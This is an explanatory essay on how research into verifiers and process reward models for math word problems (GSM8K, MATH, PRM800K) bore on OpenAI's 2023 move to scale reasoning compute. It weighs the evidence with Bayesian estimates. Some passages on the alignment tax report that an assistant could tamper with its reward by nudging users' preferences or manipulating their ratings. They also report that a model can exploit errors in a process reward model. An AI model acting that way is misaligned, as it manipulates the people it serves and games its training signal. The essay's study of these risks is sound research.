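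Davidson and colleagues warn that a high figure can also mean that extra training does little for the task. There is some reason to suspect this here, because the verifier needed surprisingly little test-time compute to make up for less training. By Jones's rate for the board game Hex, a program with a 29th of the training would need about 53 times as much test-time compute to keep up, but the verifier needed only 7 times as much. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites a similar rule of thumb that later language models need 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training. The verifier probably needed less because finetuning on 7,500 problems was a poor way to use a model as large as GPT-3.

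### A forecast of 10¹⁶ parameters

Cobbe and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to solve 80 percent of the test problems by finetuning alone. They assumed that each tenfold increase in size would keep adding the same number of percentage points, and arrived at 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They thought GPT-3 itself would need at least 100 times as much training data to reach 80 percent. They called the parameter estimate naive, but it supported their case that developers needed something other than larger models.

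Within about two years, models passed 80 percent while remaining far below that size. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9 percent of the problems when given eight worked examples before each question. This was slightly more than OpenAI's best verifier system had solved. Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, solved 63.1 percent. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) reports 78 percent for code-davinci-002 with majority voting, and lists the model at 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. *TinyGSM* collects scores from 2023, including 82.3 percent for a finetuned model with 70 billion parameters and 97 percent for GPT-4, each from a single attempt without a verifier.

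The forecast assumed that a developer would finetune GPT-3 models on GSM8K's training problems. The later models had better pretraining, better prompts or far more training problems, so their results don't show that the trend was wrong under its own assumptions. But an executive who took the forecast as proof that larger models would not succeed at mathematics would have been badly mistaken.

Someone reading Wei and colleagues in 2022 could reasonably have decided to build a larger model instead. Their worked examples lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's score from 4.0 to 2.4 percent but raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. A single answer from PaLM also took about a 65th of the computation that OpenAI's best system used, assuming solutions of equal length and excluding the computation needed to read the examples.

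Google's researchers also tested whether the extra computation alone helped. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of its working, it did no better than when it answered immediately, so longer output was useful only if it contained reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had mentioned a similar effect only briefly. Their finetuned 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2 percent when it had to answer directly.

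### A replication with much smaller models

*TinyGSM* is a good check on the original result because it used different models and had them write solutions as short Python programs. The researchers had GPT-3.5 generate 12.3 million practice problems with solutions. Finetuning on these raised the GSM8K score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. The researchers then trained a verifier of the same size on the model's attempts at GSM8K's training problems. Using the verifier to pick from 48 solutions to each problem raised the score to 81.5 percent, above the 77.4 percent of GPT-3.5, which had written the practice problems.

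The verifier added 13 points, more than the 6 from doubling the generator's size to 2.7 billion parameters but less than the 24 from the practice problems. At least one of 32 attempts was correct on 94 percent of the problems, so even a good verifier left many correct solutions unused. Majority voting didn't help much, which suggests that the verifier did more than find the most popular answer.

*TinyGSM* contradicts the OpenAI study on whether the generator or the verifier should be larger. A generator with 125 million parameters and a verifier with 1.3 billion scored 76.1 percent, while a 1.3-billion generator with a 125-million verifier scored 71.7. The practice problems may explain this. After training on them, even the smallest generator scored 63 percent by itself, which left less to gain from better candidate solutions than from choosing well among them.

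Both studies used the same test, so the replication does not show that a verifier can substitute for a larger model on harder problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that it often can't. The paper tested the same verifier with generators of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On easier problems, the smaller generators were nearly as accurate as the largest and used less computation, but on hard problems the largest was clearly more accurate.

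### What an executive could infer in 2021

OpenAI's leaders knew about the result. The announcement thanks chief executive Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati for their feedback. Giambattista Parascandolo, who was testing step-by-step prompts at the company, gave feedback on the paper.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" showed that a trained score can pick out correct answers written in ordinary language, a question GPT-f had left open. The smaller system's success also meant that a model that usually failed a problem could often solve it at least once in a hundred attempts. A reader familiar with reinforcement learning might have concluded that OpenAI should train the generator by rewarding those successes. Cobbe and colleagues did not try this, so their paper offers no evidence of whether it would work.

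The paper also gave an executive little reason to spend heavily on test-time compute. The gains ended at 400 solutions, only four times the number the group normally used. All the evidence came from short arithmetic problems with a single numerical answer, unlike most of what people ask a language model. An executive would naturally have seen a verifier as a cheap way to get better answers from a model the company already had.

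A research director should therefore have become only moderately more confident that scaling reasoning compute would work. Other researchers had improved their results by ranking candidates since at least 2005, so a gain on one benchmark was fairly likely even if scaling wouldn't work. If the result was twice as likely in a world where scaling would work, a director who started at 30 percent confidence should have moved to about 46 percent. That would justify a follow-up study with harder problems and better labels, which would cost little compared with training a new GPT, but hardly a large share of the company's chips.

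## Step-level checking and its rivals, 2022 to mid-2023

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier only on whether the final answer was correct, so it could learn to approve bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number. DeepMind in November 2022 and OpenAI in May 2023 each tested whether labeling every step would work better. In the same period, other researchers, most of them at Google, got large gains from longer answers or extra samples without training a verifier. A lab could have learned the value of reasoning compute from these results as well as from verifier research.

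### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on the GSM8K word problems and measured two kinds of error. The *final-answer error rate* is the share of problems the system gets wrong. The *trace error rate* is the share of correctly answered problems in which human readers find at least one wrong step. In one example of a trace error, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly found 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, which gave the right answer, 12.

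The group built its generators in two main ways. Some imitated the worked solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of process feedback because people wrote every step. Others started with only five worked examples in the prompt and improved by *expert iteration*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers finetuned it on the good ones. In some runs they kept every solution that reached the right answer. In others, an outcome reward model chose the best of the 96, or a process reward model chose the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn.

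Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training the process reward model. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected an answer by vote, either a simple majority or one weighted by the verifier's scores.

| Training of the generator | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
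| Imitation of human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
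| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of feedback hardly affected how often the answers were right. With majority voting, the model trained only on final answers did almost as well as the one trained to imitate full solutions, although it needed a label of 1 to 4 tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But about one in five of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with about one in nine for the other model. These trace error rates are rough because the group checked 200 solutions per system and its raters often disagreed. The difference between 3.4 and 3.8 percent therefore isn't meaningful, and even the uncertainty ranges around 4.4 and 12.4 percent overlap.

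The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed with those labels only 77 percent of the time and with the human step labels 85 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

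With one answer per problem and no voting or verifier at test time, the prompted model got 54.3 percent of the problems wrong. Reinforcement learning on final answers cut this to 36.4 percent, and using the outcome reward model's scores as the reward cut it to 31.5 percent. So a developer with an answer key and no verifier could get almost four-fifths of the improvement. For the generator that had been trained to imitate human solutions and already had a verifier to choose among 96 attempts, reinforcement learning only reduced the error from 14.8 to 12.7 percent, so the gains from training the generator and from searching over its solutions partly overlapped.

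These results gave labs little reason to pay for step labels if they cared only about correct answers. The case was stronger for labs that wanted sound reasoning, though even then an outcome reward model achieved most of the benefit. A system can also use verifier scores to decide when not to answer. When the generator trained to imitate human solutions was paired with the process reward model and declined the 30 percent of problems on which that verifier was least confident, its final-answer error fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent.

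### PRM800K and the MATH test

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels did produce more correct answers, on much harder problems. GPT-4 solved about 92 percent of GSM8K by then, so they turned to MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. When MATH came out in 2021, the best model solved 6.9 percent of it. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a July talk to OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) recalled that larger models and more data had helped less on MATH than people expected.

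The generator was a version of GPT-4 that the team had finetuned to write one step per line. Human labelers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases, and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To reach 12,000, the team moved 4,500 problems from MATH's original test set into training and kept the remaining 500 for testing.

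Labeling steps only up to the first mistake made the comparison with outcome labels fairer. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information. For a wrong one, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while step labels also show where the first mistake is.

Multiplying the step probabilities to score a solution slightly favors short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, while twenty score 0.67. Using the lowest step score would avoid this problem, but the group found that the choice between the two methods made little difference.

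Labels were expensive. Lightman said the team recruited mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's at slightly better pay. To get more from each label, the team used *active learning*, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. The team favored "convincing" wrong solutions, those with wrong final answers that the latest process reward model scored highly. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to a solution of the kennel problem that ends in 49 kilograms instead of 147. The model must have missed a mistake, and the labeler's mark on the second step supplies the correction. Labeling another wrong solution that the model already scores at 0.02 would improve it very little.

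In experiments with smaller models, labeling randomly chosen solutions took about 2.6 times as many labels as active learning to reach the same accuracy. If that ratio also held for GPT-4, matching PRM800K with random solutions would have taken about 2.1 million labels. Lightman described the results as a little better, "but not a lot better".

The team sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems to compare ways of choosing an answer. It also tested 100 solutions per question on recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 had not seen in training.

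| Way of choosing | MATH, 1,860 solutions | Recent exams, 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model led at every sample count, and its lead grew with more samples. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the outcome model's small lead over voting could be luck. The process model's 8.6-point lead over voting is almost certainly too large to be luck.

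Lightman illustrated the verifier's advantage over voting with a hard trigonometry problem on which GPT-4 might make an algebra mistake in 99 solutions and get through the algebra in one. Voting can't pick out the one good solution, but a verifier that detects algebra mistakes can reject the rest. He thought this was also why giving the model a calculator had not raised the score above 78 percent.

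The widening lead is the most relevant finding for test-time compute. In 2021, the accuracy of OpenAI's smaller verifier system started to fall after 400 solutions, but the process reward model's accuracy had not fallen at 1,860. The later system had a much stronger model behind it and worked on different problems, so step labels may not explain all of the difference. Using 1,860 solutions was also impractical, because writing and scoring them takes thousands of times as much computation as giving one answer.

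The two verifiers in the table also learned from different solutions, so the comparison is not a clean test of the labels. The outcome model trained on random samples and the process model on the convincing mistakes. The team therefore trained three small verifiers on identical solutions, with the large process reward model standing in for the human labelers:

- one received a label for every step;
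- one received a single label that recorded whether the large model had approved all the steps;
- one received the usual label based on the final answer.

Accuracy was highest with labels on each step, lower with a single label based on the reasoning, and lowest with a single label based only on the final answer. Part of the improvement came from checking the reasoning, which removed solutions that were right by accident. The rest came from knowing where the mistake was. Lightman thought that much more data might close the gap between the first two methods, since a model that sees enough wrong solutions could learn where they go wrong.

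Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with DeepMind to their use of a more capable model, harder problems and far more human feedback. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's dataset. GSM8K may also have been a poor benchmark for detecting a difference, because real step labels add little when an outcome verifier already imitates them.

OpenAI used the same generator in all its comparisons, so the labelers' work did not improve the generator's first attempt at a problem. The score of 78.2 percent is therefore no evidence that rewarding good steps would make a model reason better. DeepMind's smaller study had tested that idea.

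### The negative alignment tax

An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer gives up to make an AI system behave as people intend. A high tax is dangerous because competing companies have a reason not to accept it. Lightman and colleagues argued that step-level supervision might have a negative alignment tax. A model rewarded for steps that people have approved is more likely to reason in ways people can follow, whereas one rewarded only for outcomes may settle on any reasoning that gets results. Step-level supervision also scored higher, so even a developer indifferent to safety would have a reason to choose it.

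Uesato and colleagues had added an argument about *tampering*, or interfering with the process that produces the reward. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction can raise its reward by nudging the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in the user's preferences does not affect the reward for that action, so training does not encourage the nudging.

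The evidence for a negative tax was too weak to support the argument. The safety benefit is supposed to come from training a model to reason in approved ways, but the higher score came from selecting among solutions from a generator trained with neither verifier. When DeepMind trained generators with each kind of verifier, the final-answer error was 12.9 percent with step labels and 12.7 percent with outcome labels, which suggests the tax was about zero.

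Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding good steps and rewarding good answers tend to encourage the same behavior. Uesato and colleagues expected the two to agree less in other domains because manipulating a user, for example, can raise the user's ratings. A developer who rewarded only acceptable steps would then lose those ratings, and the alignment tax would be positive again. Lightman and his co-authors acknowledged that they did not know how far their result would extend beyond mathematics.

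A process reward model is itself a neural network that can be wrong. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on its scores can exploit systematic errors in them and earn higher rewards without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that checking final answers with a program removes a learned judge that the model can exploit, while a process reward model puts one back at every step. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, later tried process reward models and gave them up. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that even a chain of steps that people would approve may not match the computation inside the network.

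A lab could reject the safety argument and decline to hire labelers, but still conclude from the higher score that GPT-4 could solve many more problems than it did on its first attempts.

### What Lightman said the work was for

Lightman's talk is useful evidence because he gave it before OpenAI had announced any reasoning model. He began by asking whether language models can reason and whether they might one day solve unsolved problems. He said the internet has many lists of things to do in San Francisco but far fewer careful solutions to mathematics problems, and his group wanted to amplify the weak signal about reasoning in internet data. He discussed alignment near the end and presented the negative alignment tax as a possibility that depended on the results extending beyond mathematics.

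He introduced best-of-N as a way to measure how good a reward model is, rather than as a proposal to use more compute on every question. He was concerned about the cost of human labor. He said that human data "just doesn't scale that well" because its cost rises in step with the number of labels, and he was trying to replace some of it with labels from models. The results were still inconclusive, since GPT-4's underlying model would often accept obviously incorrect mathematics when he asked whether it was correct.

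Understanding AI identified the same obstacle in its article on the Q* rumors, saying that training is unlikely to reach a competitive scale if a person must check every answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes how researchers later got around this by producing 1.5 million step labels without human labelers, from the same 12,000 training problems. But that work appeared in June 2024, too late to have influenced what OpenAI believed a year earlier.

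One of Lightman's open questions leads toward o1. In his results, GPT-4 could be trained to point out wrong steps but still wrote them, which he called a conundrum. The model seemed to have more mathematical understanding than it used, and he wondered whether researchers could draw on that understanding to train models that made fewer mistakes. That would mean improving the generator instead of selecting among its solutions, and Lightman got the idea at least in part from a verifier result.

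He did not say how he would do it or how much compute might be worth using on it. The audience included mathematicians and a Khan Academy executive, and an OpenAI employee was unlikely to describe secret projects to them. That he didn't mention large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about the company's plans.

### Gains without a trained verifier

By the time PRM800K appeared, at least five published studies had shown that longer answers or extra samples could improve results without a trained verifier.

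Chain-of-thought prompting required the least compute of these methods. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM had already scored slightly higher on GSM8K than OpenAI's best verifier system. Wei and colleagues also found that writing out the reasoning more than doubled the largest models' GSM8K scores but did little or nothing for single-step problems. The extra compute for a longer answer was therefore worthwhile mainly on problems that needed several steps, and labs would have to justify a reasoning model's compute on the same grounds.

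*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added majority voting to chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5 percent with one answer to 74.4 percent with a majority vote over 40 answers. The method needed no labels or further training. The gains were generally larger for larger models, so there was no reason to think that building a bigger model would make test-time compute obsolete. The researchers also found that PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions, and suggested this was why earlier researchers had trained separate models to rank them.

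Voting also worked on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. A vote over 64 solutions raised its accuracy from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, almost a year before PRM800K came out. But voting gained little beyond 64 samples, where it had already reached 97 percent of the accuracy it would get with many more, because the most common answer was clear by then.

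The chance that at least one solution was right kept rising. For the Minerva model with 62 billion parameters, 84.5 percent of the problems had a correct answer among 256 solutions, while voting chose the correct answer on 43.4 percent. Some of those correct answers came from bad reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the 84.5 percent figure would still exceed 68 percent without them. A better way of choosing could therefore have raised accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points or more.

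Programmers can often check a solution by running the code. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system that writes up to a million programs for a problem and runs them on the example tests in the problem statement. It discards the failures, groups the remaining programs by how they behave, and submits at most 10. It solved 34.2 percent of a held-out set of competition problems, and more samples produced better results. Passing the example tests doesn't guarantee a correct program, but the tests come with the problem and need no training. Nate Kushman was a joint first author of both this paper and DeepMind's study of step labels, so at least one person working on verifiers there had already seen very large-scale sampling succeed.

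The study closest to the later reasoning models used extra compute to improve the generator. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on many questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, finetuned the original model on it and repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added the successful attempts to the training data without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a model 30 times larger that was finetuned to answer directly.

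That is the same ratio as in OpenAI's 2021 paper, but this method used no verifier and only one answer per question at test time. Zelikman and colleagues described their method as approximating reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. With a model of that size, it did poorly on mathematics, getting about 89 percent of GSM8K problems wrong. Uesato and colleagues reduced the error rate to 23.5 percent by applying the method to their much larger model and adding a vote. A reader of both papers could see in 2022 that training a model on its own written reasoning worked far better with a stronger model and required only an answer key.

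### What step labels added to the case

Minerva's results had left open whether any method could use the correct solutions that voting missed on hard problems. PRM800K showed that a learned verifier could recover some such solutions, with the strongest language model of the time and at sample counts where voting had almost stopped improving. None of the five rival studies had shown this for reasoning written in ordinary language.

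Step-level checking also seemed applicable to more kinds of problem. Voting needs short answers that a computer can compare, AlphaCode needs tests, and STaR needs an answer key, but a mathematical proof has none of these. When a forum member asked about proofs, Lightman replied that checking each step doesn't require a final answer, though proofs would need more expert and more expensive labelers. He had not tried it, but the possibility would have appealed to a lab that hoped to use reasoning compute for research as well as exams.

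The gain was still modest compared with what labs could get without a verifier. On MATH, the process reward model beat majority voting by 8.6 points, while majority voting had added almost 17 points to Minerva's single-answer score. Of these studies, DeepMind's and *STaR* were the ones that trained the generator, the approach OpenAI later scaled, and both showed large gains from checking only final answers.

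After reading the 2021 paper, the research director was 46 percent confident that scaling reasoning compute would work. If the five rival results together were three times as likely in a world where scaling works as in one where it doesn't, and PRM800K one and a half times as likely, the rivals would raise her confidence to 72 percent and PRM800K would then raise it to 79. These ratios are guesses, but PRM800K would need a much higher one to be decisive for somebody who had followed the other work. It would have mattered most to someone who doubted that a language model could recognize its own mistakes on hard problems, and who considered that ability a reason to train the generator.

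## OpenAI's decision to scale reasoning in 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI was still putting most of its resources into training larger models, but by the end of the year it had decided to invest heavily in reasoning. Several people involved have since explained why. Those closest to the work describe an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to think for longer, and the model got better at mathematics and began to correct its own mistakes. None of them credits a verifier paper with persuading the company, although three of them had helped write one.

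### When OpenAI committed

Noam Brown, who moved from Meta to OpenAI in 2023, gives the clearest date. He told Latent.Space that the researchers saw "signs of life", and that the signs gradually improved as they tried more ideas. Around October or November 2023, he became convinced that the signs were conclusive and that reasoning would be "a big deal". He credits OpenAI with recognizing this and investing heavily.

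Brown was recalling events from about a year and a half earlier, and the date he gave is when he became convinced himself. OpenAI's leaders may have decided somewhat sooner or later. Brown gave no figure for the investment. The only number comes from the description of another Latent Space episode, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), with Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on o1. According to that description, the reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300. It doesn't date the growth, much of which may have come after o1's success.

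Hunter Lightman told the news site TechCrunch that research at OpenAI works from the bottom up, and that the company backed o1 once the researchers had shown it their evidence. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that OpenAI pursues a direction when "the trends start to line up". If he is right, the 2023 decision depended mainly on what the researchers could show their managers that autumn, and published papers mattered mostly because they helped start the experiments.

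### What the Q* reports establish

The public first heard of the project, called Q*, through a leak. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and within a week Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery. Hetzner (2023) summarized the story for Fortune in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. Two anonymous sources said that several researchers had sent the warning in a letter about Q*, which had solved grade-school mathematics. One of the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, acknowledged both the project and the letter in a memo to employees. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

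The day before his dismissal, Altman said at a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. He didn't name a project, so he could have meant something else. But he said this before the leak and long before Brown's interview, and he placed a major result at about the time Brown remembers.

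Later accounts connect Q* to o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes a January 2026 interview with Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 work. According to the article, he worked on the reasoning approach known first as Q*, then as Strawberry, and finally as o1. The name Strawberry has no technical meaning. As far as Lightman can tell, the team chose it because someone in the room was eating a box of strawberries when they needed a code name.

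The reports therefore suggest that OpenAI had an important reasoning result by November 2023, and that some employees thought it mattered a great deal. The reports don't describe the method. Hetzner's article mentions no verifier, search procedure or reinforcement learning. When Understanding AI's journalist linked Q* to the two verifier papers, he was guessing from OpenAI's published work, which can differ a lot from a lab's secret work.

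The detail about grade-school mathematics is also puzzling. GPT-4 already solved about 92 percent of the problems in GSM8K, so another system solving them would not have alarmed anyone. The advance must have been in how Q* solved them. The sources did not explain this, but Q* might, for instance, have been a much smaller model or have learned without worked solutions.

The reports also don't show that Q* caused Altman's dismissal. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman attributed the crisis to interpersonal tensions that the company had let build up, and said the technology was not the main story. As a co-founder and Altman's longtime partner, he has an interest in that version, but an anonymous account of one letter is weak evidence against it.

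### The model that corrected itself

The model that changed Lightman's mind outscored the systems his team had built for mathematics, and when he read its chains of thought, he saw that they were also different in character. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, go back and look for another approach, which the team called *backtracking*. Lightman had thought he would never see a language model do this, because it only ever predicts the next token.

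In the kennel problem, for example, one version of GPT-3 calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 2 × 7 = 14, and answered 49 kilograms. A verifier can reject that solution, but it then needs another sample that happens to be right. A model that backtracks might reach 49 and notice that 35 kilograms is a week's food for only one shepherd, and that 14 kilograms allows each bulldog only 1 kilogram a day. It could then correct the two figures to 105 and 42, for a total of 147 kilograms.

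Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier because language models could not recover from early mistakes. Backtracking gave the generator some ability to recover, which reduced the need for a separate model to choose among its attempts. Backtracking also addressed Lightman's July 2023 complaint that GPT-4 could learn to point out wrong steps but kept writing them.

Brown told Sequoia Capital that he and his colleagues had long discussed how to make a model recognize mistakes and try different approaches, and had tested a few ideas. At some point they decided that "at least as a baseline" they should simply have it think for longer. Researchers run a baseline as a simple comparison, usually expecting a more elaborate method to beat it. In this case, the model developed the abilities they wanted, including backtracking, without the team designing them. Lightman remembered Brown repeatedly asking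 why they didn't let the model think for longer, and each time they did, it improved.

OpenAI's managers therefore had a record score, transcripts in which the model behaved in a new way, and a trend of better results with more thinking. The trend was probably the most important for deciding how to allocate chips, because it suggested what results more compute would produce.

The new method could also use test-time compute more efficiently than best-of-N. Lightman and colleagues' verifier reached 78.2 percent on the MATH problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. If each solution had 400 tokens, GPT-4 had to write 744,000 tokens per problem, and the verifier had to read them all. A model that thinks for 10,000 tokens writes about a 74th as much. These lengths are only illustrative, but a method that did as well with one long attempt would have left far more room to increase thinking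 time before the amount of compute became impractical.

In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that the company reserves a large share of its compute for the most scalable methods. To choose these methods, OpenAI asks whether it understands a method, whether the method will scale, and whether later work can build on it or it is "a one-off". OpenAI may not have used these questions in 2023, but Brown's praise for a "clean, scalable approach" suggests that people there already thought this way. A verifier that needed mathematics and physics PhD students to label its training data would have looked hard to scale.

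After reading about both verifiers and the rival methods, the research director from the earlier sections was 79 percent confident that scaling reasoning compute would work. Suppose this experiment's result was ten times as likely if scaling would work as if it wouldn't. Seeing the result would raise her confidence to 97 percent. If she had never heard of either verifier, it would have raised her confidence from 56 to 93 percent. The verifier papers would therefore have made hardly any difference to her confidence by the time she had to divide up the chips. They could have made a larger difference a year or two earlier, when she was deciding whether to fund the experiment.

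### What the insiders say persuaded them

Brown and Lightman describe the experiment itself. Other senior people at OpenAI have explained more generally why the company turned to reasoning.

| Person | Part in the verifier papers | What he says convinced or motivated OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter Lightman | First author in 2023 | Mathematics scores above all earlier systems, and backtracking |
| Noam Brown | None | Better results and new abilities from longer thinking |
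| Łukasz Kaiser | Co-author in 2021 | Slow progress on GSM8K from making models larger |
| Mark Chen | Co-author in 2021 | GPT-4's failures on simple puzzles |
| Bob McGrew | None | Step-by-step prompting, and chains of thought that a model could learn |
| Jakub Pachocki | None | A measurable gap between the models and hard mathematics |

Kaiser comes closest to crediting a verifier paper. In *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk to OpenAI's online forum, he recalled a test on GSM8K from between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in which the models solved about 35 percent of the problems. The trend suggested that reaching 60 percent would take hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the internet did not have enough text to train such a model. He said he and his colleagues therefore looked for a way to make models more powerful without adding layers, and "that's how we got to Reasoning Models".

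Kaiser was almost certainly describing the forecast in the 2021 verifier paper. In that forecast, a model needs 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems. If GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 35 percent, each tenfold increase in size adds about 9.5 percentage points, and a model needs about 77 trillion parameters to reach 60 percent. Kaiser's figure is a few times higher, which is close for a number remembered from a chart four years later.

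But the chart he remembers shows how the models did without a verifier, and he didn't mention how much adding one had helped. By his account, the disappointing baseline motivated him. If everything in the 2021 paper counts as verifier research, his talk can support the claim that such research persuaded OpenAI, but it doesn't support the narrower claim that the verifier's success did.

The chart also can't explain the timing. By the autumn of 2023, GPT-4 had already scored far above 60 percent on GSM8K, so reaching that score no longer required another approach. The forecast could have helped start OpenAI's reasoning research in 2021 or 2022, when it still looked right, but OpenAI must have had another reason to invest heavily in late 2023. Kaiser was also giving a general audience a short history of how machines learn from less data, and he went straight from the chart to the finished idea.

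Chen describes a different problem with larger models. In OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), a recording of a December 2024 conversation with the mathematician Terence Tao, he said that the company shifted its focus somewhat after GPT-4. The model knew a great deal but made mistakes on simple puzzles. When a puzzle looked familiar, it tended to follow the pattern it knew instead of working out the answer. Chen took this as a sign that GPT-4 could not reason deeply. He added that to learn to reason, a model needs to learn from its own mistakes as well as from examples of correct reasoning. His account fits the date of the decision better than Kaiser's, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

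Sequoia Capital asked McGrew most directly what OpenAI had seen in reasoning that made it commit so far and so quickly. He compared the early models to a person who has to multiply two five-digit numbers without a scratch pad. He mentioned the public "glimmers" of an answer, such as asking a model to think step by step, and the idea that a model could learn to guide its own chain of thought. People publish their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking behind them, so the model had little to imitate and would have to discover good ways of thinking for itself. His answer is closer to Google's work on prompting and to *STaR*, which trained a model on its own successful reasoning, than to anything OpenAI had published about verifiers.

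None of the six credits the verifier papers, which counts against the claim, but not heavily. Suppose each would have had a 30 percent chance of mentioning a verifier paper if one had been decisive, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. If their accounts were independent, their silence would be about six times as likely if no verifier paper had been decisive, and an initial estimate of 50 percent that one was decisive should fall to 14 percent. But the six are current or former colleagues under similar confidentiality rules, and they have heard one another tell the story. If their accounts are worth only two independent ones, their silence is less than twice as likely if no verifier paper was decisive, and the estimate falls only to 35 percent. People also tend to remember the experiment that settled a question better than the earlier papers that made them think it was worth asking.

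### Yardstick, training ground or beaten rival

The interviews are consistent with several accounts of how the verifier work affected o1. It may have provided a way to measure progress, given the researchers practice, or only been a competing approach that lost.

There is good evidence that OpenAI used mathematics to measure its progress on reasoning. Pachocki calls mathematics benchmarks a "North Star" for the reasoning models. Kaiser's story is about a score on GSM8K, and Lightman's conviction also began with a score. Mathematics problems can be made as hard as needed and still have definite answers, whereas people can disagree about whether a piece of software is good. OpenAI could see its models progress from failing simple problems to solving them while still failing problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

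However, researchers can test a model on the problems without training a verifier. The verifiers raised the score that the new method had to beat, so without them the same result would have looked even more impressive. They may have made the success more convincing to Lightman, who knew how much work had gone into the earlier systems, but OpenAI did not need them to see that the new model was better.

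The view that work on verifiers prepared OpenAI to train reasoning models is plausible because the two involve similar methods. To train the 2021 verifier, OpenAI sampled many solutions and marked their final answers, and Kaiser describes the training of reasoning models in much the same way. A team that had built a system to do this for hundreds of thousands of solutions would have had a head start, although none of the six says that OpenAI reused one.

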